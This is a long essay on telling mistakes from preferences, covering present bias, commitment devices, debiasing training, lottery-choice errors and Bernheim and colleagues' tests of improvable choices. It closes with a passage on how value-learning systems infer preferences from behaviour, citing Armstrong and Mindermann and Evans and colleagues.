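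Giné and colleagues found signs of present bias in some farmers. Those who had originally been less patient about near dates than distant ones moved more money to the earlier date. So did farmers whom the researchers visited within six days of the first payment, by a little more than one bean on average. The researchers chose the visit days at random, so the farmers' characters do not explain that difference. Pressure from spouses and relatives did not seem to matter. Giné and colleagues concluded that commitments would help some farmers but burden others who don't need them.

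The farmers could see their old plan while they made the new one, so those who moved money to an earlier date did it knowingly. But nobody asked them which of the two decisions they stood by. A farmer who took the money early may have thought she was being weak, or that her first plan had been unrealistic.

### What a broken plan can prove

*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that researchers can conclude little from revised plans alone. In a well-known 1998 experiment that the paper discusses, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about a fifth chose one when unexpectedly allowed to choose again. Many economists have read this as a clear case of present bias.

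Strack and Taubinsky describe a person with no present bias who would do the same. On 80 per cent of days she prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit. On the other 20 per cent she already feels overfull and prefers the healthy one by 5 units. A week ahead she does not know which kind of day it will be, so the healthy snack is better for her on average by

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

Suppose a person plans to have the healthy snack but changes her mind four times out of five. Her plan and each revision were right given what she knew at the time.

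They also prove a general result for options that lie along a single scale, such as amounts of work, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Suppose a researcher knows her complete advance ranking and how often she holds each possible ranking when the time comes. The data then rule out consistent preferences only if, for some pair of options, her later ranking is always the reverse of her advance one. Real data seldom show this, because most people keep to their plans some of the time. The farmers in Malawi may likewise have known more about their needs a few days before the payment than they had two months earlier.

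Buying a commitment rules out this explanation, since a person with consistent preferences would not pay to give up the chance to respond to new information. Strack and Taubinsky add that the number of people who buy a commitment can still be higher or lower than the number whose preferences are inconsistent.

### Telling students about their own procrastination

A broken plan can also come from optimism. A student who plans to do six tasks on Monday and does three may be present-biased, caring too much about that day's comfort, or may have forgotten how busy her Mondays are. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, separated these causes by giving students information about their own past behaviour. This information doesn't make a present-biased student more patient, so she would be expected to keep postponing work but have more reason to commit herself in advance.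 An optimistic student would be expected to start making plans she can keep.

The experiment lasted two weeks and involved 209 undergraduates. Each week they divided ten dull tasks, lining up sliders on a screen, between Monday and Wednesday evening. They made the decision on Monday morning and again on Monday evening, just before starting. The morning plan normally had a one-in-five chance of counting, and the researchers measured how many extra tasks students would do to raise this to four in five. At the start of the second week, about half the students read a neutral statement of whether they had moved any tasks the Monday before and how their bedtimes compared with their predictions.

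Among students who did not see this information, those who had postponed more work in the first week tended to postpone more in the second. This connection disappeared among students who saw the information, as expected if they had been too optimistic. But for each task they had put off, informed students also became willing to do about 0.4 more extra tasks in exchange for a commitment, as expected if they were present-biased.

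Breig and colleagues then compared each informed student who changed her plan in the first week with a similar student who received no information. They attributed 39 per cent of cases to optimism, 25 per cent to present bias and 21 per cent to both, and could not explain the rest. These shares come from a few dozen people at most, because only 15 per cent of the students postponed any work in the first week and another 15 per cent brought some forward.

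The information seems to have worked mainly by making the morning plans more modest, although that estimate is less precise. Many of the students apparently erred on Monday morning by promising too much, and their evening choice was the better guide to what they wanted. The bedtimes also support this interpretation. Students went to bed an average of 38 minutes later than they had predicted, and the information reduced the chance of going to bed later than predicted by 13 percentage points.

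### Errors that people cannot see in their own choices

Some other persistent errors have little to do with willpower or planning. Almost everyone accepts the dominance rule, which is to choose the lottery with the better chances of reaching higher prizes. Yet in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who had endorsed the rule left about half of the conflicts between it and their choices unresolved. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, tested whether training could help. The three had long disagreed about this, and some of them expected the training to work well.

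They used pairs of gambles like these:

- Better gamble: a 5 per cent chance of £12, a 5 per cent chance of £14 and a 90 per cent chance of £96.
- Worse gamble: a 10 per cent chance of £12, a 5 per cent chance of £90 and an 85 per cent chance of £96.

As in Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance problem, the worse gamble lists more large prizes. Dividing each gamble into 20 tickets makes the comparison easy:

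| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Tickets 4–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gamble | £12 | £14 | £96 | £96 |
| Worse gamble | £12 | £12 | £90 | £96 |

In the first experiment, about 70 per cent of people chose the worse gamble when they saw the short form, compared with 18 per cent when they saw the gambles divided into parts. In the training, people switched between the two displays at least six times while lines on the screen showed how the parts matched. They then chose again from the short form. Of the 687 people trained, 166 changed to the better gamble but 92 changed to the worse one, so the share choosing the worse gamble fell by only 11 percentage points. A second experiment, with 1,998 people, included a group who waited for 20 seconds between choices instead of training. Their choices did not improve, so the training had a real but small effect.

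The researchers also tested whether people knew they were choosing the worse gamble. They asked 395 participants which gamble they preferred and which was more likely to give a better outcome. About half preferred the worse gamble and judged it more likely to do better, both before and after the training. In all, 92 per cent of participants always preferred the gamble they thought would do better. Some people probably misunderstood the second question, because many got it wrong for a test pair in which the gamble more likely to win had the lower average prize. They may have been judging overall value instead of likelihood, but the worse gamble also has the lower overall value, so they were mistaken either way.

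These people thought they were following the rule, because they could not see that it favoured the other gamble. This fits Bayle and colleagues' explanation of why people so rarely corrected violations of dominance.

### How long does debiasing training last?

Other kinds of training have done better. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of single sessions with an educational game or video. The sessions dealt with six biases, including anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. According to the paper, the games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately afterwards and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by about 19 per cent at both times. The improvement extended to kinds of problem that the sessions had not covered.

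Sceptics replied that people might look out for bias only when something reminds them to. To test this, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave students a decision about whether to race in a 2019 study. The reckless choice was to look for support for racing and then race. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to make that choice. The effect was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11 days.

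Results across the whole field are more modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training improved students' scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to put the typical trained student ahead of about 60 per cent of untrained ones. Every trial had flaws in design or reporting that might have distorted its results. Swaryandini and colleagues also question how far the lessons carry over from the classroom to real decisions.

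The longest-lasting effects come from a university course. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students who took a critical thinking class with 284 who took other philosophy classes. The class taught five rules, including that money already spent is no reason to carry on with a plan and that a correlation alone does not show a cause. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as a young person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already put into it, and students readily agreed to the rule. They spent the rest of the semester on cases where it was harder to see that the rule applied. When they missed one, the teacher reminded them of the easy case, and they admitted the error, "often with some chagrin".

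Before and after the course, students rated how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no support) to 7 (very strong support). For the case about money already spent, the average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4 among trained students and stayed at about 5.5 among the others. The course also greatly improved students' answers on three other rules. Students already did well on the fifth rule, which concerns the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. Sixteen months later, 28 of the trained students and 66 of the others answered new questions. The trained students still did much better on the same four rules, by 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, although they had lost some of their gain on correlation and cause.

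The students chose their own classes, and one question per rule is a weak test. The course graded them on applying the rules, so some may have learned which answer their teacher wanted without changing their minds. That possibility matters most for the bias about money already spent, which most of the students in Frisch's experiment defended. But the last test was ungraded, and the trained students still applied the rule. If they meant those answers, their earlier ones were mistakes by their own standards, and one semester of practice was enough to correct most of them.

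Expertise alone gives less protection. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested professional philosophers for order effects, in which a person's verdict on a moral case depends on which case she read before it. Bishop and colleagues cite this work among studies suggesting that philosophers have biases similar to other people's. Order effects are especially hard to notice in oneself. Someone who reads the cases in one order never finds out what she would have said if she had read them in the other, so she can sincerely reject the bias without knowing that it has just affected her.

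### Seeing the error and making it anyway

Training people to notice errors will help only if they then correct them. In *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition* (2016), Walco and Risen looked for people who notice an error and leave it uncorrected. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slower kind that can check and overrule it. In the paper's 2017 journal version, Walco and Risen object that such theories often assume that anyone who detects an error will correct it. They instead treat detection and correction as separate steps, and use the term "acquiescence" for following an intuition despite recognizing that it is wrong.

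One of their four studies offered a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two trays:

- Tray A: 10 red marbles and 90 white ones, a 10 per cent chance of winning.
- Tray B: 1 red marble and 8 white ones, an 11 per cent chance of winning.

Tray B gives the better chance of winning, but many people feel drawn to Tray A because it has more red marbles, ten in all. In a control version, Tray A held 1 red marble and 9 white ones, so its chance of winning was still 10 per cent, but it no longer had more red marbles than Tray B. The other studies used a game of exchanging lottery envelopes, the card game blackjack and a football coach's decision.

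Walco and Risen counted a choice as acquiescence if the person had a faulty intuition, acknowledged that it was irrational, and followed it anyway. They found people who did all three, even when following the intuition put them at a disadvantage. Bownds (2017) writes in *When intuition overrides reason* that between a third and a half of people followed their intuition after showing that they understood which choice was more likely to pay off.

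In the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, Walco suggested that people are more likely to acquiesce to an intuition they know is irrational when ignoring it seems worse than ignoring the rational answer, or when they can set aside what they know to be true in general by telling themselves that this case is special.

### What each cause says about a person's values

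An observer can learn little about what a person values from a choice that persists because she did not notice the error. Someone who takes the worse gamble because she thinks it is the better one still wants the larger prizes. She would change her choice if she saw the tickets side by side, but she might make the same mistake the next day with a new pair of gambles. How often she repeats it shows how hard such errors are to spot rather than how much she likes the worse gamble.

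Weak self-control is different because the person can see what she is doing. If she has paid for a commitment, she has shown which of her two choices she wants to prevail, or at least which she wanted when she paid. If she has only broken a plan, the plan may have been the mistake, as it apparently was for many of the students who promised too much on Monday mornings. Treating every plan as a person's real preference would hold optimistic people to promises made without knowing how busy they would be. Even a commitment shows only what she wanted when the temptation was some way off, and Ericson and Laibson list as an open question which point of view should count.

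People who accept a rule and could apply it can still make errors because applying it takes effort. Bishop and colleagues point out that it would be impractical to weigh every alternative before choosing a pair of socks for the gym. The two gambles in the table above differ by 40 pence on average, and only one of the 1,998 participants in the second experiment would receive any winnings, so choosing the better gamble was worth about a fiftieth of a penny to each of them. A person who did not check may have valued her time more than that. In the training, people who switched between the displays more often made fewer errors afterwards. This fits the explanation, although careful people may both switch more and make fewer errors. If effort is the cause, people should make fewer of these errors when more money is at stake or when someone else does the arithmetic.

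Acquiescence is the hardest of the four to interpret. The person understands the choice and keeps it but does not stand by it, so it is neither a mistake nor an intentional violation. With a prize of 10 dollars, choosing Tray A costs her about 11 cents on average, and she may think that a fair price for avoiding the feeling that she turned down ten winning marbles. If so, she should switch to Tray B as the prize grows, because the cost grows with it. But if she chose Tray A because she had persuaded herself that the odds did not apply this time, she has made a second error, about the facts, and her choice is no better evidence of her values than the choice of someone who never noticed the first error.

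## How can an outside observer tell a mistake from a preference?

Most of the people in these experiments could revise or explain their choices, but regulators often have to judge choices that nobody will revisit. For example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) points out that most of the benefits of American rules on fuel-efficient cars and energy-efficient appliances are savings for the buyers themselves. Buyers could already choose an efficient car without the rules. To count the savings as a benefit, officials have had to argue that buyers are making mistakes because of present bias, limited attention or poor arithmetic. If the officials are wrong, the rules take away cars that people had good reasons to prefer.

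In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that economists use to support such arguments. In experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, the methods produced conflicting results for the same choices.

### Where a choice can go wrong

Bernheim and colleagues ask whether a choice is "improvable" instead of whether it is a mistake. A choice is improvable if a helper would choose differently with the same information as the person, full knowledge of what she wants and a perfect ability to find the best option. Someone who doesn't bother to compare two gambles when a fiftieth of a penny is at stake may be right to save the effort. Her choice is still improvable, because a helper who could compare them without effort would pick the better gamble.

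They describe the best choice as the option x, out of the available set X, that gives the largest value of

u(F(x))

F(x) stands for the possible consequences of x and their probabilities, and u for how good those consequences are by the person's own standards. A decision can go wrong in three places:

- Understanding: she overlooks an option or is wrong about the consequences, so she works with the wrong X or F.
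- Judgement: she ranks the consequences by some other standard, v, instead of u.
- Optimization: she understands the options and knows what she wants, but fails to find or choose the best one.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a failure of judgement. Suppose a critic says that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. The critic could show that they never think about their health, underestimate the risk or don't realize what diabetes would be like, but these are all failures of understanding. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the critic has no other facts to point to.

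This argument works well against an outside critic. It is less decisive when people reject their own judgement, as the smoker does when she flushes her cigarettes. She may know everything relevant about smoking both when she flushes them and when she craves one an hour later. Her two judgements conflict, so at least one of them departs from u, but we cannot tell which from any fact about cigarettes.

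People do sometimes fail to optimize, but these failures are hard to detect. A cautious person might compare the average winnings of two lotteries because that is easier than working out how much she minds the risk. She would look like someone who doesn't care about risk, and testing whether she understood the lotteries would not reveal her mistake.

Economists use such tests to identify the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices they take to reveal what a person values. They start with all her choices and remove any that a test flags as improvable. A choice that passes may still be unsound, because each test detects only certain faults. Asking people to revise their choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, is one such test, but the three that Bernheim and colleagues examined don't require anyone to change her mind.

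### Two patterns that might be errors

In the main experiment, 999 Americans chose between lotteries online. In one kind of problem, the choice was between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was always a dollar more or a dollar less than the lottery's average payout. For example, an 80 per cent chance of $30 is worth $24 on average, so the sure sum was $25 or $23. Someone who cared only about averages would take the sure sum half the time.

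Small-stakes risk aversion means choosing a safe option over a small gamble that pays more on average. Standard theory has trouble explaining it, because winning or losing a few dollars hardly changes how rich a person is. In one part of the experiment, people took the safe option 74 per cent of the time.

Other problems tested for the common ratio effect by dividing every chance of winning by five. The choice between $25 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $30 became a choice between a 20 per cent chance of $25 and a 16 per cent chance of $30. People chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often in the scaled-down version. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues had already found that random noise does not explain this effect, but a systematic error could still produce it.

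### Checking whether the person understood

The most widely used method tests whether people understood what they were choosing. Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to fill in a table for each option, giving the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and its prize. Participants got 11 per cent of the tables for risky problems wrong.

Both patterns were stronger among people who filled in the tables correctly. People took the sure sum 75 per cent of the time when their tables were correct and 67 per cent when they were not, and the common ratio effect was 15 percentage points with correct tables and 8 with incorrect ones. If misunderstanding caused the patterns, they should have been weaker with correct tables, so by this test neither pattern is an error.

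To find out how many errors the test misses, the researchers also used problems with no risk. Here every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to work it out from a formula. An 80 per cent chance of $30 became a certain payment of 0.8 × $30, or $24. Anyone who chose $23 instead had made an error, whatever her attitude to risk. The results, as shares of all choices in these problems, were:

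| | Chose the larger sum | Chose the smaller sum |
|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 74.5% | 2.7% |
| Table incorrect | 14.9% | 7.9% |

The test therefore missed 2.7 / (2.7 + 7.9), or about a quarter, of the wrong choices. It probably misses more when there is risk, because without risk, someone with a correct table has only two fixed sums to compare. When people chose between the same lottery and each of the two sure sums, 6 per cent of the time they turned down the higher sum but accepted the lower one, which suggests a mistake. The test caught only a quarter of these reversals.

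Asking more questions would not necessarily help. Asking people for a lottery's average payment would expose errors by those who care about the average, but it would also flag as mistaken those who never worked it out because they don't care about it.

### Asking how confident the person is

Another method relies on the person's own doubts. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Bernheim and colleagues took a rating below 50 as a sign that the choice could be improved, and 11 per cent of the risky choices were rated that low.

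People took the safe option in 43 per cent of the flagged choices and 78 per cent of the rest. The common ratio effect was 19 percentage points in the unflagged choices but reversed, at −15 points, in the flagged ones. By this test, the people making errors were those who did not show small-stakes risk aversion or the common ratio effect.

But someone who bets on an 80 per cent chance of $30 can be sure that the bet is right for her and unsure that she will win. To find out which kind of doubt people meant, the researchers asked another 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for not being fully confident. They explained each reason with a story about a man choosing between two social events. Four of the reasons, such as not understanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, suggested that the choice might have been a bad one. The other four, such as liking both options almost equally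 or picking an option that might turn out badly, did not.

Reasons of the first kind got the top rating for only 22 per cent of the risky choices, and reasons of the second kind for 87 per cent. (The total exceeds 100 because of ties.) For half of the choices, the top reason was that the chosen option was risky. When there was no risk, reasons that suggested a bad choice got the top rating 52 per cent of the time, so the same rating can mean different things in different problems. The result changed only moderately when another 349 people answered a more precise question about how certain they were that the choice was their best one given their preferences.

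People's explanations of their doubts are also unreliable. The researchers estimate that 26 per cent of those who chose a sure sum attributed their doubts mainly to the riskiness of that option, although it had no risk. The explanations also covered any rating below 100, and someone who gives a 90 may have different doubts from someone who gives a 30. Bernheim and colleagues reply that if people cannot explain their doubts reliably, there is even less reason to treat a low rating as an admission of error.

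### Looking for the same pattern where there is no risk

A third method can detect errors that people are unaware of. The researcher removes the feature that might justify a pattern of choices and checks whether the pattern remains. The leading example is *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024). Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes holding $25 each and 10 holding nothing. In the lottery version, people received the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which here is $22.50 for certain. Oprea measured how much people valued each set by having them choose between it and a rising list of sure sums.

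Oprea was looking for two patterns that Kahneman and Tversky set out to explain with prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. The first is the fourfold pattern. Compared with the average payout, people pay too much for a small chance of a gain and too little for a large chance. They also pay too much to avoid a small chance of a loss, but gamble when a loss is likely. According to prospect theory, this happens because people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The second pattern is loss aversion, in which losses count for more than gains of the same size.

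Mirrors involve no probabilities, and any answer other than the average loses money, so neither pattern should appear in them. But among the 184 people in the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14 per cent showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is what everyone should do if the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk.

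Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely errors people make because lotteries are hard to value, and that economists should therefore disregard the patterns when working out what is good for people. He claimed only that the prices people put on lotteries are a poor guide to their real attitudes to risk, not that they have no such attitudes. The patterns were also weaker among university students playing for five times as much money. In that group, the fourfold pattern was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong.

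### Were Oprea's subjects confused?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of each riskless mirror was at or close to the correct amount, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory.

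Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that careless answers can look like prospect theory. Suppose someone answers at random on a scale from 0 to 25 dollars. Her answers will average $12.50, which is far more than the average value of a 10 per cent chance of $25 ($2.50) and far less than that of a 90 per cent chance ($22.50). About 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave answers that made no sense on any theory, such as valuing the 10 per cent chance above the 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

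Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that his critics got their result by switching from means to medians. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors departed from the correct amounts in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries were still correlated. He also argued that the comprehension questions were meant as training, and that errors fell by more than half as people worked through them. People who made more comprehension errors showed the patterns more strongly in both lotteries and mirrors, which would be odd if they had simply mistaken mirrors for lotteries.

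Random answers could explain that last result, since they pull valuations of both lotteries and mirrors towards the middle. Oprea counts hasty and inattentive answers as responses to complexity, so he could accept this explanation and still call the patterns errors. But this would require earlier participants to have been about as careless as his, and the figures for senseless answers suggest they were not.

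The decision theorist Peter Wakker accepted Oprea's basic finding but not his account of prospect theory. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he pointed out that Kahneman and Tversky had based the theory on general principles of perception, which also apply without risk, and had called some of its consequences "normatively unacceptable". Oprea uses the word "preference" only for what is good for a person by her own standards, whereas economists commonly use it for whatever she chooses. Wakker thinks this difference led many readers to believe that Oprea had refuted prospect theory as a description of behaviour. The two agree that the patterns are irrational, but Wakker would keep prospect theory and use it to estimate these distortions and subtract them from people's choices.

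### What happens when people see that there is no risk

Bernheim and colleagues could test the confusion argument directly, because their tables showed whether a person thought a riskless problem involved risk. They also tried several ways of making the difference between risky and riskless problems clearer. In the table below, the "safe" option in a riskless problem is the one matching the safe option in the risky version. Someone who made no errors would choose it half the time. The common ratio effect is in percentage points.

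| Version of the experiment | Safe option, risky | Common ratio effect, risky | "Safe" option, no risk | Common ratio effect, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices first, tables afterwards | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 14 | 56% | 8 |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 14 | 60% | 4 |
| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76% | 10 | 53% | 2 |

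In the first row, the patterns are almost as strong without risk as with it, so the matching method would classify both small-stakes risk aversion and the common ratio effect as errors. When people first had to fill in a table or read a reminder in a red box, the patterns mostly disappeared from the riskless problems but stayed in the risky ones.

The tables also showed that the patterns were stronger in the 12 per cent of riskless problems that people described as risky. In those cases, people chose the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time, with a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the others, the figures were 53 per cent and 4 points. People who misdescribed a problem seem to have applied their ordinary attitudes to risk where there was none, which is not evidence against using those attitudes where the risk is real.

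If careful people both notice the absence of risk and avoid errors in general, they should also show weaker patterns in the risky problems. But in these experiments, people who made no comprehension errors took the safe option in those problems slightly more often than the others did (77 versus 71 per cent in the main experiment). Oprea found the opposite tendency in his own data, so this point is less secure.

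Even with the confusion removed, people still chose the smaller sum 27 per cent of the time in Oprea's format with a reminder, but their errors were no longer biased much towards the "safe" option. Some of the remaining bias in the other versions probably came from people who distrusted their own arithmetic and so avoided options that required it.

This removes the main reason for calling the two patterns errors, but it does not show that they are sound preferences. A person could misjudge a lottery in a way they would not misjudge any riskless problem, and the test of understanding might not detect it.

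### Is it worse to discard a sound choice than to keep an error?

Bernheim and colleagues are more worried about tests that flag sound choices than about tests that miss errors. One reason is that observers can combine tests. Suppose three independent tests each miss a quarter of the errors and wrongly flag a sixth of the sound choices. After all three, the surviving shares are:

Errors: (1/4)³ = 1/64, or about 2 per cent

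Sound choices: (5/6)³ = 125/216, or about 58 per cent

A later test can catch an error that an earlier one missed but cannot restore a sound choice already thrown out. This argument depends on having several good tests, but Bernheim and colleagues found serious faults in two of the three they examined. If only one test works, the errors it misses stay in the data.

Missing mistakes can do more damage than discarding sound choices. Suppose 1,000 people choose between products A and B. Of these, 700 choose soundly, 400 for A and 300 for B. The other 300 all choose B because of the same misunderstanding, so B wins by 600 to 400. A test that never discards a sound choice but catches only a quarter of the mistakes leaves B ahead by 525 to 400. A test that catches three-quarters of the mistakes but discards a sixth of the sound choices leaves A ahead by about 333 to 325. The second test gives the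 right result despite discarding more than 100 sound choices, because it discards them at the same rate for A and B.

Wrongly discarding choices misleads an observer when the discarded choices are mostly of one kind, as they were with the confidence ratings. Dropping people who gave low ratings removed mostly those who had taken risks, which made the group look more cautious than it was. An observer therefore needs to know which kinds of choices a test wrongly discards, as well as how often it does so.

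Bernheim and colleagues' other reason is the classical liberal principle that no one should overrule a free choice without strong evidence. That is a good reason for caution about bans and mandates, but discarding a choice as evidence does not overrule it. An economist can decide that a purchase reveals nothing about what the buyer values and still leave her free to make it again. Keeping the choice as evidence can also harm her if someone later relies on it to act for her, as a value learner might.

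Even in decisions about mandates, an observer can harm people by wrongly overriding a choice or by wrongly respecting it. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein describes supporters of coercion who object that people's choices sometimes ruin their lives, and opponents who reply that what looks like a mistake to outsiders may not be one. With fuel-efficiency rules, a regulator who wrongly treats a buyer's choice as a mistake makes her pay for efficiency she does not want, while one who wrongly respects it leaves her with fuel bills she would have paid to avoid. Which error is worse depends on how much money is involved and how easily she can undo the result, and a general preference for keeping choices in the data does not account for either.

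## Can a value learner separate mistakes from values by watching behaviour?

An economist who suspects a mistake can question the person or set her another problem. A value learner often has only a record of what she did. Suppose a phone's log shows a woman leaving home, walking along the road to a café and stopping at a doughnut shop on the way. The two meals are worth this much to her:

| | When she eats | Later | Total |
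|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 10 | −12 | −2 |
| Café meal | 3 | 3 | 6 |

She also has present bias, with β, the weight on everything later than now, equal to 0.5. At home, both meals are still in the future:

Café: 0.5 × (3 + 3) = 3

Doughnut: 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1

She sets out for the café. At the shop door, the pleasure of the doughnut is immediate and the café is still some way off:

Doughnut: 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = 4

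Café: 0.5 × (3 + 3) = 3

So she stops for a doughnut. A second woman who has no bias and likes doughnuts more would produce the same log. She gets 10 units from a doughnut, with no bad effects later, and 6 from the café, so she was heading for the shop all along. An assistant should guide the first woman to the café by a road that avoids the shop, but take the second straight to the shop.

### Any values fit any behaviour

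*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this ambiguity is completely general. In the paper, a reward function R describes what a person values, and a planner p, which includes her biases, turns R into behaviour. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. The learner sees π and has to work out R without knowing p.

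Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is simple, since one such planner produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the learner assumes something about the planner. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly. They compare this result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

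The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measured it as regret, the gap between the reward that the best policy would bring and the reward that the learner's policy brings. They used a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the learner must pick one of two meals for someone, and each meal's value to her is between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs if it picks a meal worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case average regret to 1, and no other rule does better.

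### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then constructed three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

- A planner that copies the behaviour, with an empty reward function. The walker wants nothing, and takes this route because her planner always produces it.
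- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action brings the most reward at once, with a reward of 1 for everything she does and 0 for everything else. She wanted each step for its own sake, including the stop at the shop.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the least immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for everything she does and 0 for everything else. She dislikes every step and always picks the worst action available.

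A learner that accepted the first pair would have no reason to do anything for her. If it accepted the second, it would reproduce her behaviour, including the doughnut. If it accepted the third, it would steer her into doing anything except what she does.

For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy π. Turning π into one of the absurd pairs takes only a few more lines of code, so each absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

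A similar trick reverses a sensible explanation. If −p is the planner that flips the sign of every reward before planning, then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

For the walker, this makes the doughnut worth −10 when she eats it and 12 later, and the café meal worth −3 both times. Her planner has the same present bias but picks the option with the lowest score. At home the café scores −3 and the doughnut 1, so she sets out for the café. At the door the café still scores −3 but the doughnut scores −4, so she eats the doughnut. This pair of values and planner predicts exactly what she does, but an assistant that relied on it would take her to the doughnut shop, because under these values the doughnut is worth 2 in total and the café meal −6.

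These results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express steps such as flipping a sign in a short program. One can invent languages in which they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones, partly because a sensible pair has to account for the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

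Preferring simplicity leads the learner to an absurd pair if the conjecture is right. Even if it is wrong, the sensible pair may be only about as short as its rivals. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. The learner's choice between pairs of similar length could then depend on the programming language used, which has nothing to do with the person.

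This ambiguity is a bigger problem for a value learner than for a physicist. In physics, a trivial law plus a complete record of events also fits all the data, yet physicists still find useful laws, and they mainly need those laws to make good predictions. All the pairs above predict the walker's behaviour perfectly, but the learner must also identify her reward function, because it will use that function to choose actions she has not taken.

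The ambiguity is much milder when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that for a person who follows a known Boltzmann-type planner, any two reward functions that fit her behaviour differ only by amounts attached to situations, such as a bonus for arriving somewhere that she loses on leaving. These amounts do not change which action is best. Most practical systems therefore assume a planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, report that both fields assume people maximize their expected rewards, with some randomness. Google Maps used this approach to learn route preferences from 110 million trips, and the quality of its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 per cent. But if travellers took some roads only because they overestimated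 the traffic on others, the method would treat their error as a preference for those roads.

### Inferring the bias from the route

A year before that proof, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) described a learner that allows for particular biases. The paper's walkers moved around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each place had an immediate value and a delayed one, as in the table above. A walker could have false beliefs about which places were open, and could discount the future in a way that produced present bias. A sophisticated walker, unlike a naive one, could take a longer road to avoid temptation.

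The learner considers every combination of values, beliefs, type and strength of bias, and amount of random noise. It uses simulation to work out how likely each combination is to produce the observed route, then applies Bayes' rule.

The route is informative because the second doughnut shop is closer to the start, and an unbiased doughnut lover would have gone there. A walker who heads for the café and then stops at the farther branch probably changed her mind on the way. The learner also infers a range for how much she values the café. With a β of 0.5 and the doughnut values above, the café must be worth more than −2 in total, or she would not have set out for it, and less than 8, or she would not have given in.

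Some explanations still fit equally well. The following figures are invented to show how:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of taking this route | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the café but has present bias | 45% | 80% | 78% |
| Prefers doughnuts and knows both branches | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Prefers doughnuts but does not know the nearer branch | 10% | 80% | 17% |

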